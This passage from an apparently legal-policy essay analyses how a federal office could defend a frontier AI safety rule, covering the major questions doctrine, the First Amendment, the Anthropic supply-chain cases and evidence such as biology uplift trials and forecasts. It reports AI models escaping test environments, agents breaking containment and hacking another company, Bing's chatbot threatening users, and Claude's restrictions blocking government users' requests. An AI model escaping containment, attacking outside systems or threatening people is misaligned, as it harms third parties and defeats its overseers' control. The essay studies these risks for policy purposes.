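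A court would probably see mandatory approval of frontier models as a major question, given the money involved and the number of people who use them. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. That seems right for mandatory approval, though an agency might be able to require some testing or reporting under its existing powers.

A new statute would remove most of the problem. But if Congress required approval before "release" and the office also demanded it before training, the developer could argue that the office had claimed a major power Congress never gave it. The developer could make the same argument if the office used a duty to evaluate models as authority to ban them. The office might answer that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to national security. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in a 2025 concurrence that the Court had not applied it in that area, but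 no majority has adopted an exception.

The developer would probably also argue that the rule violates the First Amendment by requiring a license to publish. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms that developers write but not a model's weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training and that determine the model's output. The law is unsettled. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged a licensing requirement for his encryption program, and a trial court agreed that software could be speech, but the litigation left no binding precedent. Even if the amendment applies, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow an approval system with adequate procedural safeguards. They think the government would have much more trouble defending a law that made AI research secret, because it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

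### National security and the Anthropic cases

Courts usually give the government extra deference on national security. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the American market. TikTok objected that the government had no evidence that China had used the company to get Americans' data, but the justices accepted as a reasonable inference that China might do so. This would help an office defend a rule based on the risk of attacks that had not yet happened, although the Court was reviewing an act of Congress, not an agency's rule.

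No US court seems to have reviewed an agency's finding that AI could cause mass deaths or escape control. Two courts have reviewed a finding that an AI developer was a security risk, and reached opposite results. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. When the department asked to use them for any lawful purpose, Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a "supply chain risk", and it did so on March 3 under two different laws.

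In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations on August 27. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she thought a company that openly insists on contract terms doesn't fit that description. She also applied *State Farm*'s four grounds for finding a decision arbitrary. The department had written its four-page risk assessment one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. It first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, then argued that the company might supply a sabotaged update. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to understand.

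The government asked for the "most deferential" review, using the language of *Baltimore Gas*. Lin answered that even with "maximum deference" she could find no reason to suspect sabotage. The department had also declared that milder measures wouldn't work, but hadn't discussed any. Lin thought its reasons looked like a pretext, as in the census case, and she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process.

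Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a fair concern about the contract, but the department could have dealt with it by buying from someone else, which Lin agreed it was free to do.

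The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on September 25, 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the department had "ample support" for excluding Claude. Restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The department and the company had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas, which left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed.

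The 2018 law in that case lets the court overturn an exclusion that is arbitrary or lacks substantial support in the record. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that Katsas gave the department "more deference" because the question involved national security. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects mainly to how the majority read the statute. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate and deceptive subversion.

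The two statutes explain part of the difference, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary". The judges also saw the evidence differently. Lin saw an early problem with Claude at a health agency as one Anthropic had promptly helped to fix, while Katsas treated past refusals as evidence that the model might fail the military in future. Both readings are plausible, so how much each judge deferred to the government probably mattered.

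The D.C. Circuit ruling offers the Commerce office some support. At the argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judges who think this way may be receptive to an agency that cites the same features as reasons to fear a loss of control. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) points out that these features aren't unique to Claude. That weakened the case for singling out one company, but it would help a rule covering every frontier developer.

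The support is limited because the military was deciding what to use in its own systems. A rule that keeps a product from everyone restricts much more, and a Commerce Department office can't claim the military's expertise. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military gets AI during an active conflict. The invented rule would affect a whole industry, and without a war the balance could be quite different.

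The ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The office would have its best claim to national-security deference on the risk of attacks, where it could rely on intelligence about terrorists and foreign weapons programs. Some of that evidence would be classified. A court can examine it in private, but the developer's experts couldn't respond to it, so the judges would have less help finding mistakes. The APA also exempts military and foreign affairs functions from the usual comment process. A rule on commercial AI models would fit that exemption poorly, and an office that relied on it would risk losing before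 the court considered the evidence.

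## The evidence a frontier AI safety rule would need

To defend its rule, the Commerce office would need evidence that frontier models make a catastrophe more likely. It could use tests of the models, trials with people, incident reports, developers' policies and experts' forecasts. A developer's lawyers would find weaknesses in each of these, so the office should combine several and address studies with contrary findings.

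### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as answering difficult virology questions or breaking into a practice computer network. These tests are quick enough to run on every new model. They used to be good at ruling out danger, because a model that knew less biology than a biologist was unlikely to help attackers much. By 2025, models scored too well for the tests to do this. A researcher writing for METR (2026), which tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

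AI also helps novices with computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

The developer would object that answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. A court would ask whether the test has a rational relationship to the danger, as it did when the EPA modeled a solid as a gas. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) favors regulating AI but warns that standardized tests are often poor guides to real-world effects. The office would therefore want evidence from an actual laboratory.

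### The trial with 153 novices

The result of the largest public trial of this kind would help the developer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that represent the steps of making a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks.

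If the office cited the computer-based results and ignored this trial, it would probably lose under *State Farm*. But it has good answers to the trial's results. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The group with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the trial tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

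The models were also old. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). At one stage, the original analysis counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, but only 29 went on to use materials and a method that could have worked. The models often gave wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

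These answers show that the trial doesn't settle the question, but they don't prove that newer models are dangerous. The office earlier assumed that a model would raise a group's chance of a successful attack fivefold, from 1 to 5 in 10,000, which would add 200 expected deaths a year. If the true factor were 1.4, the model would add only 20, and a factor of 2.6 would add only 80. The comparison is rough, because the trial tested novices on separate tasks and a real group might include trained scientists. Still, the office would have to explain why its figure is so much higher.

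The best explanation would be a new trial with current models. Under *Prometheus*, agencies don't generally have to commission their own studies, but the Fifth Circuit faulted the SEC for ignoring practical suggestions on how to measure the effects of its buyback rule. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million. The office would need about 870 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent. At the same price per person, that trial would cost about $11 million, which is small compared with the cost of the rule.

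### Incident reports

By late 2026 the office could also cite real incidents. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. These incidents are good evidence that a model can get around its restrictions, which is one step in the loss-of-control argument. They don't show that people couldn't shut such a model down, or that many people would die.

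The developer would add that a model may break a restriction because that is the easiest way to finish its assigned task, rather than because it has aims of its own. It would also ask how many times the models had run without trouble. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in 10 million test runs one year and 80 in 100 million the next. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen by 80 percent.

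The reports are also incomplete. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings. But when one company's agents broke containment and hacked another company, the state said the incident had not met the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Where the law doesn't require a report, a company may prefer to say little. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

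The office could make this evidence much stronger by collecting reports of near misses on a standard form, along with the number of runs and the logs, and by having independent investigators work out what caused each one.

### Developers' own policies and safety cases

Many developers have published safety policies that treat some model abilities as dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) describes thresholds for helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. The developers promise to tighten security and strengthen safeguards as a model approaches a threshold.

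The office could argue that the companies that know these models best take the dangers seriously. This argument would be stronger if a developer had held back a finished model because it failed a safety test, since the delay would have cost the company money. The developer's lawyers would answer that a company may take precautions to protect its reputation without having found that a disaster is likely. They could also say that a federal rule would add little if companies already hold back dangerous models. The office would have to show that some developers haven't promised to do this, or that they can drop their promises under commercial pressure. It should also ask for the test results behind each decision, since an announcement alone gives a court little to evaluate.

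A safety case would give the office more to examine. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An AI developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or that its safeguards would stop people from using that ability. If the argument depends on a filter blocking 99 percent of dangerous requests, the office can test whether the filter does so.

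A developer writing a safety case wants approval, so the office should check the safety case before accepting it. A poor safety case doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, which matters if the statute puts the burden of proof on the office. If Congress made developers prove their models safe, the safety case would probably become the most important document in the record.

### Expert judgment and forecasts

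Some of the office's figures, such as the number of groups that will try to make a weapon, have to come from judgment. In structured expert judgment, experts estimate probabilities separately, explain their reasons and answer test questions whose answers are already known, so that an agency can see whose estimates to trust.

The novice trial provided an unusual chance to check experts in this way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27 percent of the participants with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate. The virologists' median was 40 percent and the superforecasters' was 16 percent. The groups were small, but the result gives an agency reason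 to be cautious about relying on its own specialists. *Marsh* allows that reliance if the specialists are qualified and their opinions are reasonable, even if they forecast badly.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The median fell to 0.2 percent after the forecasters learned the trial's results. When they imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median was 0.7 percent.

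An increase from 0.3 to 0.7 percent is 0.4 percentage points, twice the 1 in 500 that the office estimated for a fivefold effect. That gives the office some support, though the forecasters also counted accidents and outbreaks that are costly but less deadly. The developer would point out that the same forecasters expected only 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial. The forecasts therefore support the office only if it first shows, with other evidence, that current models give much more help than the 2025 models did.

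### Evidence the public can't see

The most persuasive evidence may be the hardest to publish. Detailed results from a biology test could help an attacker, developers treat some of their data as trade secrets, and intelligence on terrorists is usually classified.

The EPA lost a case in 2024 because it had not made some of its evidence public. It had ordered seven companies to test whether an industrial chemical, 1,1,2-trichloroethane, harms the reproduction of birds. The Toxic Substances Control Act required it to explain why it needed the test and to consider alternatives to animal testing. In its published order, the EPA said only that no suitable alternative existed. Its internal files showed that it had considered several computer methods, and its lawyers gave sensible reasons in court for rejecting them, such as that one method made predictions about harm to aquatic species but not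 to birds.

Judge Henderson (2024), in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, refused to count the EPA's internal files, which the companies had seen only after they sued. The act requires substantial evidence in "the record taken as a whole", and she held, relying partly on *Chenery*, that this can't include material the agency hadn't disclosed when it acted. The court also refused to consider an industry consultant's report, because the industry could have sent it to the EPA earlier. The court canceled the order, although the EPA could probably have saved it by publishing a few more paragraphs.

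The ruling interprets one statute, under which the D.C. Circuit applies a stricter form of substantial-evidence review than under the APA. In the data-processing case, Scalia had accepted that the record of an ordinary rule may contain some material the challengers never saw. Even so, the AI office shouldn't rely on secret evidence to justify its rule. It could publish its methods and overall scores, withhold the dangerous details, and let the developers' experts examine those details under a confidentiality agreement during the comment period. If the office needs classified intelligence, it should ask Congress to specify in the statute how a court may use that intelligence.

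### When the record goes out of date

The 2025 trial ended in August, and its results came out the following February. If the office proposed a rule six months later, finished it in another year and defended it in court for a year after that, judges would decide the case in August 2028 on three-year-old evidence. According to the METR post, four new frontier models appeared during the trial.

A measurement of how much AI helps people can quickly become outdated, because newer models can help much more. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot, unrelated to biology, in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster using one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

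Because a court normally considers only the evidence the agency had when it decided, the office couldn't update an outdated record during the lawsuit. But it could tie its finding to a test score instead of to particular models. If a trial showed that models above a certain score substantially help novices, the finding would also apply to later models that score as high. The METR post proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each model in between. The proposal covers only releases that a developer can partly reverse by tightening safeguards, so it wouldn't suit a model whose weights anyone can download.

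The statute should also make the rule easy to update. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that Congress is too slow for this approach to work nationally and should let an agency make such changes itself. The agency would probably still have to take public comment on each change.

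### How much evidence to demand before acting

Policymakers disagree about how much of this evidence a government should have before it regulates. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill on frontier AI, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In an article the same year, 17 researchers wrote that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". A premature rule can lock in tests or safeguards that turn out not to work.

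Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard can prevent people from ever gathering the evidence. Companies control much of the information about their models and fund much of the research, and some harms are hard to study until they happen. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew safely nine times before it exploded. They distinguish rules on what developers may do from rules on how developers work, such as requirements to keep records or report incidents. They argue that ignorance about a risk is a reason to adopt the second kind.

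*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested around the time of the veto, comes fairly close to this view. It counts modeling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harms, and recommends policies that generate more evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to do this and says that some risks that were hypothetical a year earlier are now "serious, documented concerns".

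Both sides can therefore support testing and reporting, and they differ mainly on restrictions. That seems right to me, and the law already works somewhat this way. In *Vinyl Institute*, the court held that the EPA could order a test without first showing that birds encounter harmful amounts of the chemical, because the order's purpose was to find out more. An office should expect to need much better evidence to keep a model off the market than to test it.

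### A model record

Suppose Congress lets the office regulate models that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public, and also tells it to consider costs. The office narrows its rule to models that could help with biological attacks and promises a decision within 30 days, which cuts the rule's cost to $300 million a year. It runs the trial with 870 novices, and 5 percent succeed without AI and 15 percent with it. These figures and those in the table are invented.

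| Part of the record | What the office writes |
|---|---|
| Finding | Models above the threshold would roughly triple the chance that a group trying to build a biological weapon succeeds. With five such groups a year, this adds about a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. |
| Evidence | The new trial; test scores linking its results to other models; the history of past attempts; experts' estimates, with their accuracy on earlier questions; and the 2025 trial, with reasons for giving it less weight. |
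| Stated uncertainties | The trial is consistent with an increase of anywhere from 1.9-fold to 4.7-fold. Nobody knows how well success at separate tasks predicts success in a real attempt, or exactly how many groups will try. |
| Alternatives rejected | Requiring developers only to test models and publish the results would prevent 30 expected deaths a year for $100 million. Approval would prevent 50 for $300 million, so each further life costs $10 million. |
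| Costs | The benefits are $650 million a year if each life is worth $13 million. The rule pays for itself if models raise a group's chance of success at least 1.9-fold. |
| Date for review | The office will repeat the trial with new models within 18 months. The approval requirement ends unless the office renews its finding. |

The office leaves loss of control out of this finding because the evidence for it is weaker. It uses the incident reports to support a separate requirement that developers test for the problem and report near misses.

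The developer would probably challenge the office's estimate that five groups a year would try to build a weapon. If only two did, the benefits would fall to $260 million, less than the cost. The office can't rule out the lower number by experiment. It would have to defend its estimate with history and intelligence, and say openly that it would rather risk an unnecessary approval process than an attack on this scale. The statute's wording gives it some room to make that choice.

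The office should choose a review date it can meet. The judge in *MetLife* held the council to its own published guidance, and a developer could similarly cite a missed deadline against the office.
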